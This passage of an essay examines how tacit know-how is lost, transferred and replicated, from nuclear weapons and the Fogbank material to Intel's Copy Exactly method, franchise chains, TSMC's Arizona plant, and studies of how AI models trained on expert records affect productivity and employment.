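MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented, and building them again would partly require reinventing them. People at Los Alamos worried about losing this knowledge. Fialka's *Los Alamos Lab Tries to Stem the Decline of Bomb Know-How* reported that one retiring designer, John Richter, could claim 42 tested warheads, when China had built and tested 45 in its history.

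The two sociologists themselves say that the interviews should be discounted somewhat. Some of the testimony came from a campaign against a complete ban on nuclear tests, when the designers' profession was under threat and they had reason to call their judgment irreplaceable. The designers also worked on highly refined weapons with little room for error, whereas cruder designs tolerate more. The sociologists therefore turn to history. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the first American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs and set out to copy it. They still needed four years, slightly longer than the original project, and their leader said that they had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

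That isn't clean evidence of tacit knowledge, though, because much of the Soviet effort went into building an atomic industry from nothing. The study also acknowledges that, as far as is known, every later country's first test succeeded, and that in most of the well-documented cases the country had little personal help from earlier programmes. Capable people could evidently re-create the missing knowledge, although it took several years and great expense. "Uninvented" therefore seems too strong a word for anything except the practical ability to build such weapons soon.

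### Fogbank

The United States later had to relearn part of its own weapons production. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American warheads. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of the weapons, officials decided in the early 1990s to end production and dismantle the plant. They then needed more Fogbank to extend the life of the W76 warhead. A 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal, cited in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, dates the decision to restart production to 2000 and reports that almost all institutional knowledge of how to make Fogbank was gone by then.

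Replacing it was slow and expensive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank* describes parallel efforts to build a new plant, start small-scale production at a temporary site and find a less hazardous substitute. The new plant cost $50 million.

Government bodies disagree about whether this counts as forgetting. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. In a statement that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reproduces, the NNSA denies that it lost the recipe. It blames the ordinary difficulty of starting up a complicated production process, though it admits that the retirement of experienced staff made this harder. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an organization can have a recipe in its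 files and still lack the plant and people to follow it.

The Los Alamos article describes a problem that fits neither account very well. The first new batches had quality problems even though the staff believed they were following the old process. They eventually traced the trouble to a missing impurity that the finished product needed. The supplier's original raw material had happened to contain it, but modern purification removed it. The original workers hadn't known, even tacitly, that the impurity mattered, so better records or interviews with retired staff might not have revealed it.

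Los Alamos now treats preserving knowledge as a job in itself. A magazine from Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes both a research centre that preserves weapons knowledge and new ways of teaching that knowledge to staff.

### What output figures measure

A learning curve relates production cost to cumulative output, so anything that makes production cheaper over time can produce one. Jovanovic (1995) warns that much apparent learning by doing results from investment when a new product starts up, such as training the workforce, assigning extra engineers and getting new equipment to run. Those expenses come early and their benefits last, so measured costs fall as output accumulates. He still thinks the many real and experimental examples make a strong case for learning.

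Economists had long used the yards that built Liberty ships as a textbook case of learning by doing. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, studied Calship, one of the largest of these yards, and attributed nearly all of its rise in output per worker to more equipment, new production methods, fuller use of capacity and lower quality. He measured quality by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to threaten its crew's lives. The published version, Thompson (2001), is more cautious. It finds that estimates of learning are sensitive to the new data on equipment and that some of the gain economists had counted as learning came at the expense of quality.

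Even where the learning is real, the curve doesn't show what kind of learning took place. Three plants could all follow an 80% curve, one because its welders became more skilled, another because an engineer redesigned the fixtures, and a third because somebody wrote a better schedule. An AI developer could copy the schedule into a context window in seconds. The redesigned fixtures would help any newcomer who could do the physical work, including a robot. The welders' skill might not be written down anywhere. An employer deciding whether AI copies could take over would learn more from a case like the car plant's second shift, where the people changed but the equipment and procedures stayed the same.

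## How know-how moves between people, sites and firms

The second shift at the car plant started with the fixtures already adjusted and the procedures in place. A firm that opens a plant in another country has to bring both, and an outsider who wants to do the same work starts with even less. The outsider can read what the firm's experts have written, train under them, hire them away or try to reproduce the whole site.

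### Written instructions and the TEA laser

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at ordinary atmospheric pressure, although its builders had repeatedly heard that the principle could not work. The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) used the laser to study how scientists learn from one another. It suited the study because whether a newly built laser worked was a clear test of whether the knowledge had been passed on.

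Collins, a sociologist, interviewed in depth the members of seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and later scientists at the North American laboratories that had passed the technique to Britain. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried and there was plenty to read. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a group that already had a working laser, or exchanged staff with it. Of the twelve main links he traced, four involved someone spending a long period at the other laboratory. The contact also had to be with the right person. Scientists twice told him of failed attempts to learn from somebody who had all the details but had never built the laser.

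Collins later gave Physics Today an example of what a circuit diagram leaves out. The laser has a large, heavy capacitor wired to its top electrode. Someone working only from the diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, but then the laser fails because the wire is too long and its inductance (opposition to sudden changes in current) is too high. A visitor to a working laboratory would have seen the capacitor held up next to the electrode on a metal frame.

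This knowledge is easy to write down once somebody has noticed it, so it was tacit only in that people had not put it into words. Scientists also withheld some know-how deliberately. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove priority but never enough to let anyone else do the work. Visitors to rival laboratories got truthful answers, but their hosts didn't volunteer anything the visitors hadn't thought to ask about.

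In other cases the experts themselves didn't know what mattered. One had four conflicting theories of how the lasers worked. Another laboratory passed on equations for the curve of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One group tried to follow the equations and found it impossible. A second British laboratory had filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins thinks cooperation between the British groups could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 on this one part.

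The study covered only seven laboratories, and Collins calls the case untypical because the field was so new that nobody had picked up the relevant skills in training. A later article gave more detail, including scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American group set out to build a laser from it, though they first phoned the authors to check the tolerances. The study is good evidence that the papers of the time were not enough, but weaker evidence that no text could have been.

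Knowledge can take much longer than this to spread. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes Russian measurements of how little energy sapphire loses as it vibrates. Western scientists managed to repeat them only in 1999, about twenty years later, and Collins attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not been passed on.

### Teachers, transferred staff and pizza stores

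Apprenticeship teaches much of what a text leaves out, because the learner can watch, try and be corrected. It is slow, and it takes up the expert's time as well as the learner's. The weapons designers needed five years to become useful. One of the TEA laser's inventors told Collins that he had travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and that demand for his appearances had halted his development programme all that year. The British government laboratory that taught most of the others became harder to reach as enquiries increased. Moving an expert is quicker than training a new one, but the old site loses that person's expertise, at least until they return. A developer can start another copy of a model without taking existing copies away from their work.

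Whether one site learns from another's experience depends partly on whether they share an owner. Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, used weekly data to follow 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania for a year and a half. The stores were all franchises of the same corporation but belonged to ten different franchisees. A store's unit costs fell as it gained experience, although the knowledge behind the savings faded quickly. Stores also benefited from the experience of other stores with the same owner, but not measurably from that of stores with different owners.

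The corporation's manuals were presumably available to all 36 stores, so something else must have passed between stores with the same owner. Conversations and shared managers are the obvious candidates. It is unclear from this result why the know-how didn't spread to stores with other owners. A franchisee has little reason to help a neighbour cut costs, and may also never meet the neighbour's staff.

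A later study of pizza restaurants in Texas, *Franchising, Ownership, and Experience*, helps separate these explanations. Restaurants were less likely to fail if their owner already had experience nearby, but the owner's experience far away did not help. Owners have good reason to share what they know with their own distant restaurants, so unwillingness can't explain the difference. Either the knowledge was hard to send far, or it was useful only locally and so not worth sending.

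### Szulanski's ranking of the obstacles

Large firms often contain one unit that does something far better than the rest. *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (Szulanski, 1996) reports frequent performance gaps of two to one between otherwise comparable units of the same company, and occasional gaps of ten to one. Managers usually blamed jealousy between units or a unit's refusal to use anything it had not invented itself.

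Szulanski tested this view at eight companies, including Chevron, Kaiser Permanente and Rank Xerox. He collected 271 questionnaires about 122 attempts to transfer 38 practices, such as procedures for developing software. For each transfer he approached the unit that had the practice, the unit that wanted it and a third party. He called a transfer "sticky" if it kept producing problems that the people involved could not handle routinely. He measured stickiness from before the decision to transfer until the practice had become habit, and also asked about nine possible causes of it.

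He then used canonical correlation, a method for relating one group of measurements to another. If $x_i$ are the scores for the possible causes and $y_j$ the scores for the difficulties, the method chooses weights $a_i$ and $b_j$ to make

$$\operatorname{corr}\Big(\sum_i a_i x_i,\; \sum_j b_j y_j\Big)$$

as high as possible. The highest value was 0.87. Because the scores are on a common scale, a larger weight means that a cause contributes more to the match.

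| Possible cause of difficulty | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recipient lacks the background to absorb the practice | 0.53 |
| Nobody is sure why the practice works | 0.34 |
| Distant or laborious relationship between the units | 0.33 |
| Recipient lacks motivation | 0.18 |
| Organization does little to support transfers | 0.10 |
| Practice is unproven | 0.09 |
| Source seems unreliable | 0.09 |
| Source lacks motivation | 0.05 |
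| Recipient is poor at making new practices routine | −0.25 |

A recipient's ability to absorb a practice depends mostly on what it already knows. An accounts department that has never tracked costs by activity will struggle to adopt another department's method, however keen both are. The negative weight at the bottom surprised Szulanski. He suggests that units that are good at holding on to routines also hold on to their old ones, which they have to unlearn before adopting new ones.

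The top three stayed in the same order when Szulanski repeated the analysis with more of the data (142 responses rather than 87), but the order of the smaller weights changed. He also warns that the design cannot establish causes and that failed or abandoned transfers were hard to find. His choice of companies may matter even more. He picked firms that had strong incentives to transfer good practices and were already trying to, so unwillingness to share may have been rare among them. His ranking seems a reasonable guide to firms that want to spread what they know, but it does not apply to Collins's universities, which competed with one another.

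### Copying a whole factory

Chipmakers face the same problem in an extreme form, because making a modern chip takes a very long series of steps that affect one another in ways nobody fully understands. Intel used to let engineers improve a process while they moved it from the development plant to a production plant, and each factory in effect went through the same learning curve by itself. In one generation of chips, a reliability problem delayed a new factory by three months, and the factory's yield (the share of chips that work) took about a year to catch up.

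For its next generation, in the 1990s, Intel introduced a method called "Copy Exactly!". Engineers had to reproduce everything that might affect the process, down to the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them, unless this was physically impossible or a change had an overwhelming advantage. They then compared the new plant with the old one at four levels:

1. the physical inputs to each machine, such as gas flows, temperatures and pressures;
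2. the result of each step, such as the thickness of a film;
3. test structures that combine several steps;
4. the finished chips.

Each level had to pass a statistical test before the engineers went on to the next. If one failed, they had to find the cause rather than compensate by adjusting another setting, since that might disrupt something nobody was measuring. Anyone could still suggest an improvement, but all the plants had to adopt it together.

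Intel's new plants matched the yields of the development plant from the start. Copying also made faults easier to find. When a subtle defect appeared in the chips' metal lines, the engineers only had to check the few known differences between the plants and look for copying errors. They traced the defect to a typing mistake in a recipe within a week. Other things at Intel may also have improved between the two generations, but this case shows why copying would help.

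MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Replicate Success* mentions that Intel even used identical paint on the walls of its chip plants. The paint may have made no difference, but finding out which details can safely vary takes experiments, and copying them all is sometimes cheaper. Copying all of a model's weights likewise avoids having to find out which ones matter.

Local engineers lose much of their freedom when plants must be kept identical. In a talk published by STVP (2024), an entrepreneurship programme at Stanford, an Intel executive recalled that when staff asked to vote on the idea, he counted 21 people in the room, agreed, and gave himself 22 votes. He admitted that the rule still drove many employees "nuts" because they wanted to tune their own plants. Keeping plants identical also takes continuing work, and Fong points out in *Evaluation of Continuous Batch Processing for Vertical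 Diffusion Furnaces* that accounts of the method cover the first transfer much more than this upkeep.

### What chains copy

Fast-food chains did something similar long before Intel. Sidney Winter, who co-developed the theory of routines, and Szulanski gave a general account of this in *Replication as Strategy* (2001). They found companies in more than 60 industries that grew by opening large numbers of similar outlets. Such a company first experiments with a few outlets until it has a business model that works. It then stops changing the model and opens more outlets, using a successful one as a template.

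It is hard to know what to copy. Winter and Szulanski call the ideal answer the "Arrow core", after Kenneth Arrow: all the features that are worth copying and can be copied, and the kinds of place where they will work. Foss (2009) explains in *Tracking a Moving Arrow Core* that no one can work this out in advance, so a company learns it by opening outlets and seeing how they do. For example, a café chain may believe that customers come for the coffee, then discover after three failures in the suburbs that its first branch had relied on customers from a railway station.

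*Reproducing Knowledge: Inaccurate Replication and Failure in Franchise Organizations*, by Winter, Szulanski and colleagues, found that outlets that strayed from their chain's template were more likely to fail. The study covered nearly 2,500 outlets of an American chain that sells photocopying, office supplies and business services. All of them opened between 1991 and 2001, and 111 closed during that time. The finding runs against the view of many managers that a new outlet should adapt to its surroundings because the people there know the market best. Some outlets may have strayed because they were already in trouble, which would make adaptation look worse than it is. Still, the finding fits the experience at Intel, where well-meant local improvements were a main source of delay.

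### Can corporations evolve?

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that corporations do not evolve. Evolution requires variation, selection and replication. Companies vary widely, and bankruptcy selects among them, but a new company set up by a large one may be nothing like its parent. If companies could clone themselves, Gwern writes, the descendants of one superb firm from fifty years ago should have taken over the economy by now. Eliezer Yudkowsky made much the same point in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, adding that much of a company's personality comes from its top officers, who cannot be duplicated.

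Both cite the Price equation, a general formula for how selection changes a population. A simpler approximation is enough to see what is at stake. Let $S$ be the amount by which the parents of the next generation outperform the average, and $h$ the fraction of that advantage their offspring inherit. The average then improves in each generation by

$$\Delta = hS.$$

Suppose the firms that start new firms are 20% more productive than average. If the new firms inherit a tenth of that advantage, average productivity rises by 2% in one generation and by about 10% over five generations. If they inherit nine tenths, it rises by 18% in one generation and by about 129% over five, provided enough variation remains to select from.

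The evidence on replication suggests that $h$ depends on what is being copied and who owns it. For the yield of an Intel plant, $h$ was close to one. Savings discovered in one Pennsylvania pizza store reached other stores with the same owner, but not those of other franchisees. The success of chains in dozens of industries is hard to reconcile with Gwern's flat claim that businesses can't replicate, which amounts to saying that $h$ is close to zero for corporations.

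However, these companies replicate individual plants or outlets. McDonald's can open another restaurant far more easily than it can create a second company with a head office able to find a new template. The people who worked out the original template stay where they were. Exact copying also removes much of the variation that selection would need, which is why Intel relied on engineers to improve the process rather than on closing bad plants. Gwern is therefore mostly right about whole firms, and Szulanski's two-to-one gaps show that even parts of one company often fail to copy the best part.

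Superb firms have not taken over the economy, but this is weaker evidence that know-how is hard to replicate than it seems. These firms are limited partly because their knowledge is specific to an industry or a market, and better replication would not change that. The Arrow core includes the conditions under which a business model works, and a perfect copy of an excellent hamburger chain would still be no good at making computer chips.

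In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel builds on Gwern's argument and calls the ability to evolve the most profound difference between AI firms and human ones, because AI firms could copy their culture and institutional knowledge along with their staff. This would overcome the obstacle Yudkowsky describes, that officers cannot divide, and would raise $h$ for everything in the weights and stored notes. Copying the files would not copy the firm's premises, suppliers or customers.

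### A chip plant in Arizona

The largest current attempt to reproduce an industrial site abroad is in Phoenix, where the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC is building a group of factories. The company announced the project in 2020 and planned full production at the first factory for 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that TSMC had moved the date to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled staff to install advanced equipment and had trouble over safety and management. TSMC also delayed the second factory from 2026 to 2027 or 2028.

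Yet the first factory performed well as soon as it began producing. In October 2024, the head of TSMC's American business said its yield was 4% higher than at comparable factories in Taiwan (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC Arizona fab delivers 4% more yield than comparable facilities in Taiwan*). By July 2026, the factory was increasing its output and contributing to profits (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). The second factory should reach volume production in the second half of 2027 (GeekRadar, 2026, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*).

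So running the process, the delicate part, seems to have transferred better than building and staffing the plant. But TSMC sent people rather than relying on documents. TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers went to Arizona on three-year assignments, many of which are now ending. The high yield therefore shows what a new site can do with experts from the old one. If the yield holds up after they leave, that will be clearer evidence of how much the American staff have learned.

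### Three sources of delay

Some of the delay in Arizona came from a shortage of technicians, who take time to train. AZ Big Media's *ASU-TSMC program propels semiconductor careers* (2026) describes one response, a course that Arizona State University developed with TSMC. The laser builders' repeated visits and the largest weight in Szulanski's table also reflect the time people need to learn. Copying a model removes this delay wherever the model already has the skill, because the new copy has the same background as the old one, so a firm could start a thousand copies in Phoenix without moving any engineers from Taiwan.

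Other delays come from incentives. The universities Collins studied withheld information to protect their research, and the franchisees in Pennsylvania may have had similar motives. In Arizona, TSMC had to reach an agreement with the construction unions, which more training would probably not have achieved. Copying avoids the problem of employees who hoard knowledge to stay indispensable, since an employer can duplicate a model without its cooperation. But Szulanski's results suggest that hoarding was a minor obstacle inside the firms he studied. Conflicts of interest remain between firms, because a developer has good reason to keep its weights from a rival, and a customer has good reason to keep its notes from both companies.

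Differences between sites cause delays that have little to do with skill or goodwill. TrendForce lists water supply in the desert, complex regulation, slow visas and a labour shortage among TSMC's problems. Even Intel had to make exceptions to exact copying in Europe, where the mains voltage and frequency differ from those in the United States. Using copies of an AI model would let a firm avoid visa delays for any work the model can do remotely. The firm would still have to secure water, satisfy local regulators and find out which of the old plant's settings don't suit the new one.

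## How much tacit knowledge training can capture

Copying can spread only the skills that training has put into a model's weights. For most of the history of computing, machines seemed unable to acquire skills that people could not put into words.

The MIT economist Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, named this limit after Polanyi, the philosopher of tacit knowledge. A conventional computer program is a list of instructions, so somebody has to be able to state a rule before a computer can follow it. A payroll clerk can state the rule for overtime pay, but a waiter who can usually tell when a table wants the bill can't state the rule he uses. Autor used the paradox to help explain why computers had taken over much routine office and factory work while employment grew in both better-paid and worse-paid jobs.

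In 2014 he still thought tasks that need adaptability, common sense or creativity would be immensely hard to automate. But he also described how computer scientists were already trying to get round the paradox with machines that learn from human examples, which can infer rules that people follow without being able to state them.

### Patterns that nobody stated

Suppose a firm has records of an expert's work, where $x_i$ is what the record contains about case $i$ and $y_i$ is what the expert did. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible:

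$$\max_\theta \sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Nobody has to know why the expert chose $y_i$. Perhaps experienced support agents ask about a customer's browser first whenever a complaint has a certain wording. The weights can reflect this habit even if no agent has noticed it. The developers probably won't notice it either, because training doesn't produce a list of rules. Training therefore skips the conversion into explicit knowledge that Nonaka and Takeuchi described. The skill remains tacit, but the developers can now copy it by copying the weights.

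This method can't recover anything that the expert relied on but the record omits. Call the missing information $z$. Even with unlimited records and a perfect training run, the model can learn only an average over the possible values of $z$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(y \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid x).$$

Suppose a mechanic replaces a bearing when he hears a particular rattle, but the maintenance log lists only each machine's age, its hours of use and the parts he replaced. If 30% of machines with the same age and hours rattle, the best possible model trained on this log gives each of them a 30% chance of needing a new bearing, while the mechanic can hear which ones need it. Running more copies of the model would not improve its predictions. Adding a microphone would, because it would move the rattle from the unrecorded information $z$ into the recorded information $x$.

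Imitation also reproduces bad habits, since the training target $y_i$ is whatever the expert did, wise or not. If the records include results, developers can favour the examples that turned out well or reward the model directly for good results. A model trained on results may outperform the people in the records.

### What the records are likely to contain

How much training misses depends on the kind of tacit knowledge. Collins, who studied the laser builders, later divided it into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if somebody made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies but can't explain. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society rather than to any one person.

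The position of the laser's capacitor was relational tacit knowledge. Anyone who had seen a working laser could have described it, but nobody had. Training can capture a lot of this knowledge, because working records often contain details that nobody set out to explain. A photograph of the laboratory would have shown the metal frame, and a firm's emails, chat logs and old versions of its software contain many similar details. At their usual rate, the weapons designers at Livermore would have judged roughly 20,000 damaged parts in ten years for each weapon system. If the plants had photographed every blemish and filed the photograph with the designers' verdict, they would have had a good training set for one part of the designers' judgment. A model trained on it would have learned what the designers thought, but not whether they were right.

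Getting access to the knowledge is a bigger obstacle here than putting it into words. Commoncog, a website about business expertise, notes in its account of Collins's scheme that people sometimes leave knowledge unspoken because they don't want to share it. For example, a developer can't train on a rival's private files.

Some tacit knowledge is somatic, meaning that it depends on the body, such as knowing how to balance a bicycle. Text contains little of this knowledge. Video contains more, but it doesn't show how hard a welder's hand presses, which sensors could measure. A robot's body also differs from the welder's, so her exact movements may not work for it and it may have to practise. These limits matter a good deal for assembly-line work but hardly at all for office work done by email.

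Collective tacit knowledge is harder to classify. In *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of Collins's book, Taber (2013) explains that the brains of people in a society are connected somewhat as neurons are within one brain. Individuals draw on this shared knowledge. The cyclist who learned in Delhi can balance just as well in Oslo, but she doesn't yet know when drivers there will give way to her. She will learn this by riding among them, and she will keep up if their habits change.

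Language models belong to no society, but they have picked up more collective knowledge than one might expect because people record so much of their social life in text. A model can write a tactful letter of condolence even though nobody gave it the rules. But its knowledge stops when its training data ends, and it is richest for groups that write a lot in public. People in an office may all understand that "I'll look into it" means no, for example, but they have probably never explained this online.

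Some knowledge leaves no record. Most conversations at a workbench are lost, as are the options an expert briefly considers and drops. The original makers of Fogbank never knew that the impurity in it mattered, so no one could have taught a model or an apprentice about it.

### Support agents and an assistant trained on their chats

Customer support by text chat is close to the best case for training, because the customer's problem, the agent's reply and the outcome are all logged. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents at a large software company and around three million of their chats. The company gradually gave some agents an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. It suggested replies during chats, which agents could ignore. About 1,300 agents had access, according to NBER's research summary *The Economics of Generative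 AI*.

Because agents got the assistant at different times, the economists could compare how much each group improved:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{with assistant}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{without}}.$$

If agents with the assistant went from solving 2.0 problems an hour to 2.5, while agents without it went from 2.0 to 2.2 over the same months, the assistant's estimated effect would be 0.3 more problems solved an hour. Subtracting the second group's gain removes improvements that would have happened anyway, provided the two groups would otherwise have improved by similar amounts.

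Agents with the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour on average, but the effect differed greatly between new and experienced staff. In the 2023 version by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, novice and low-skilled agents improved by 34%, and experienced, highly skilled ones barely changed. In the published article, less experienced agents became both faster and better, while the most experienced became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly.

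The economists infer that the assistant spread the practices of the best agents. Its suggestions drew on data from high performers, who would therefore have had the least to learn from it. Agents who followed the suggestions more closely also gained more. During software outages, when the suggestions stopped, agents who had been using the assistant still did better than they had before they got it, so they had evidently learned something and were not just pasting in replies.

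If the inference is right, the company moved good practice from its best people to its newest, which Szulanski's firms found very difficult. It did so without asking the best people to explain their methods or spend months beside a trainee. It also moved local knowledge, since the chats were about the company's own products.

The assistant also improved agents' fluency in English, so part of the gain among new agents may have come from clearer sentences rather than from the experts' way of diagnosing a problem. Quality dropped slightly among the best agents, which suggests that the model's advice was sometimes worse than their own judgment and that it had not captured everything they knew. GPT-3 is very old by current standards, and a stronger model trained on the same chats would presumably capture more. But no model could have found the answer to a problem in those chats if no agent had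 solved it yet, so when the company released a new product, somebody still had to work out the first answers.

### Developers working on code they know well

A trial of experienced programmers seemed to point the other way. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran it from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers who contributed to major open-source projects listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, most of them an hour or two long. For each task, researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

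METR's researchers suggested several likely causes of the slowdown, including the developers' close familiarity with their projects and the tools' lack of unwritten knowledge about the code. For example, a developer may know that an ugly function has to stay as it is because an important user depends on its odd behaviour, though the code has no comment about this. If an AI tool tidies the function up, the developer has to notice the change and undo it. But the researchers also listed unreliable output, the size and complexity of the projects and too much optimism about AI. Random assignment gives good evidence that AI slowed these developers down, but it can't separate the causes, so the trial is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge than people sometimes think.

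The 19% figure is now out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial that METR began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Trial and developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
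| From August 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, but Becker and colleagues think the true speed-up was probably larger than these numbers, because the trial had begun to lose the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers.

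The ten returning developers presumably knew their projects at least as well as before. If the slowdown came mainly from the tools' lack of project knowledge, newer tools must have either picked up some of that knowledge or managed without it. Agents that read widely through a codebase before changing anything could do this. An agent that has also read the test written for the odd function, and a four-year-old complaint from the user, is less likely to treat the function as a mistake. In Collins's terms, a good part of what the developers knew would then have been relational, and the evidence for it was already in the project's files. But more reliable code would have produced the same improvement, and nobody has run an experiment to separate the two explanations.

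Later evidence points to bigger gains, though it bears less directly on unwritten knowledge. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much AI raised the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. METR is wary of these self-reports because developers in its first trial misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points.

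METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot study that gave participants different AI models, so nobody had to work without one. Participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those who used Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that users of the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight. However, everyone had the same assigned task, so no participant had the advantage that made the original trial interesting, which was years spent on a project of their own.

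METR has also examined AI's effect on research inside Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, where unwritten knowledge should matter least.

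Ordinary software firms may better show where tacit knowledge still matters. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data on 300 million work events at 718 firms that had adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review, in which a colleague checks a change before it goes into the product. Reviews took longer, reviewers commented more, and a larger share of changes needed revision. This could be because agents lack the unwritten knowledge of a project's requirements that reviewers often have, or because agents make ordinary mistakes more often.

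### Codified and tacit work in the employment figures

If AI is good at what people have written down and poor at what they learn from experience, it should affect new workers more than old hands. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, look for this in American payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They rank occupations by how much of the work a language model could affect and divide them into five groups. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Relative to the less exposed groups, the shortfall is

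$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 19\%.$$

Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew. The gap among young workers opened mainly because firms hired fewer of them, not because firms dismissed more. It was also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright rather than to help with them.

According to an earlier version of the paper, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2026), AI replaces the "book-learning" at the core of formal education, which is mostly what young workers have to offer, but may be less able to replace the "idiosyncratic tips and tricks that accumulate with experience." The August 2026 version adds a test of this idea. The economists gave each occupation one score for how much it relies on codified knowledge, meaning documented knowledge that people can learn from courses and manuals, and another for how much it relies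 on tacit knowledge. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations with high codified scores, and older workers' employment grew faster in occupations with high tacit scores.

The codified half of this result stops being statistically significant once Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of college graduates in each occupation, though the tacit result for experienced workers holds. The same adjustment halves the main gap for young workers between the most and least exposed occupations, from about 18 percentage points to 9. The researchers argue that AI may have its effect through education, since universities teach codified knowledge. That is possible, but the cause may instead be something else that hurt recent graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

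It is also hard to attribute the whole decline to AI, because employment in the most exposed occupations had been falling relative to the least exposed since mid-2020, well before ChatGPT. At first this only reversed a pandemic boom, and by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, the exposed occupations were back at about their earlier relative position. They then fell roughly another 17 points, which the end of the boom can't easily explain.

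The payroll sample may also exaggerate the gap. From 2022 to 2024 the gap was about 13 points in that sample but about 2 points in the government's American Community Survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a different government survey and found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, relative to either earlier summers or older graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their own results as descriptive facts rather than estimates of what AI caused.

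Even if AI did cause the gap, the labels "codified" and "tacit" may not describe it well. According to the paper's appendix, a language model scored 7,514 job titles after being given examples of each kind of knowledge. The examples list medicine as codified because medical schools teach it, although diagnosis was one of Polanyi's examples of a tacit skill. They also list programming as codified, although METR's researchers thought the developers were slowed partly by unwritten knowledge. They list customer service as tacit, but the strongest evidence that a model can learn experts' unspoken habits comes from that field, and it is one of the occupations in which young workers have lost ground.

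A support agent's tricks are tacit, but she types them into a log every day. A plant manager's knowledge of which supplier to trust may be just as easy to put into words, but he may never have written it down. An index of how much of each job leaves a usable record would probably predict the effects of AI better than one based on how people learn the job. It would also separate experienced workers who are safe because no model has their skill from those who are safe for now because nobody has trained a model on their files.

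## What a deployed model keeps through its context and stored notes

A firm can train a model on its files, but it can also leave the weights alone and let the model read the files when it needs them. A model's output depends on the text in front of it as well as on its weights, so better text can produce better work from the same weights. Given only the details of a case, $x$, a model chooses its answer according to $p_\theta(y \mid x)$. With extra text $c$ in the context window, it chooses according to

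$$p_\theta(y \mid x, c).$$

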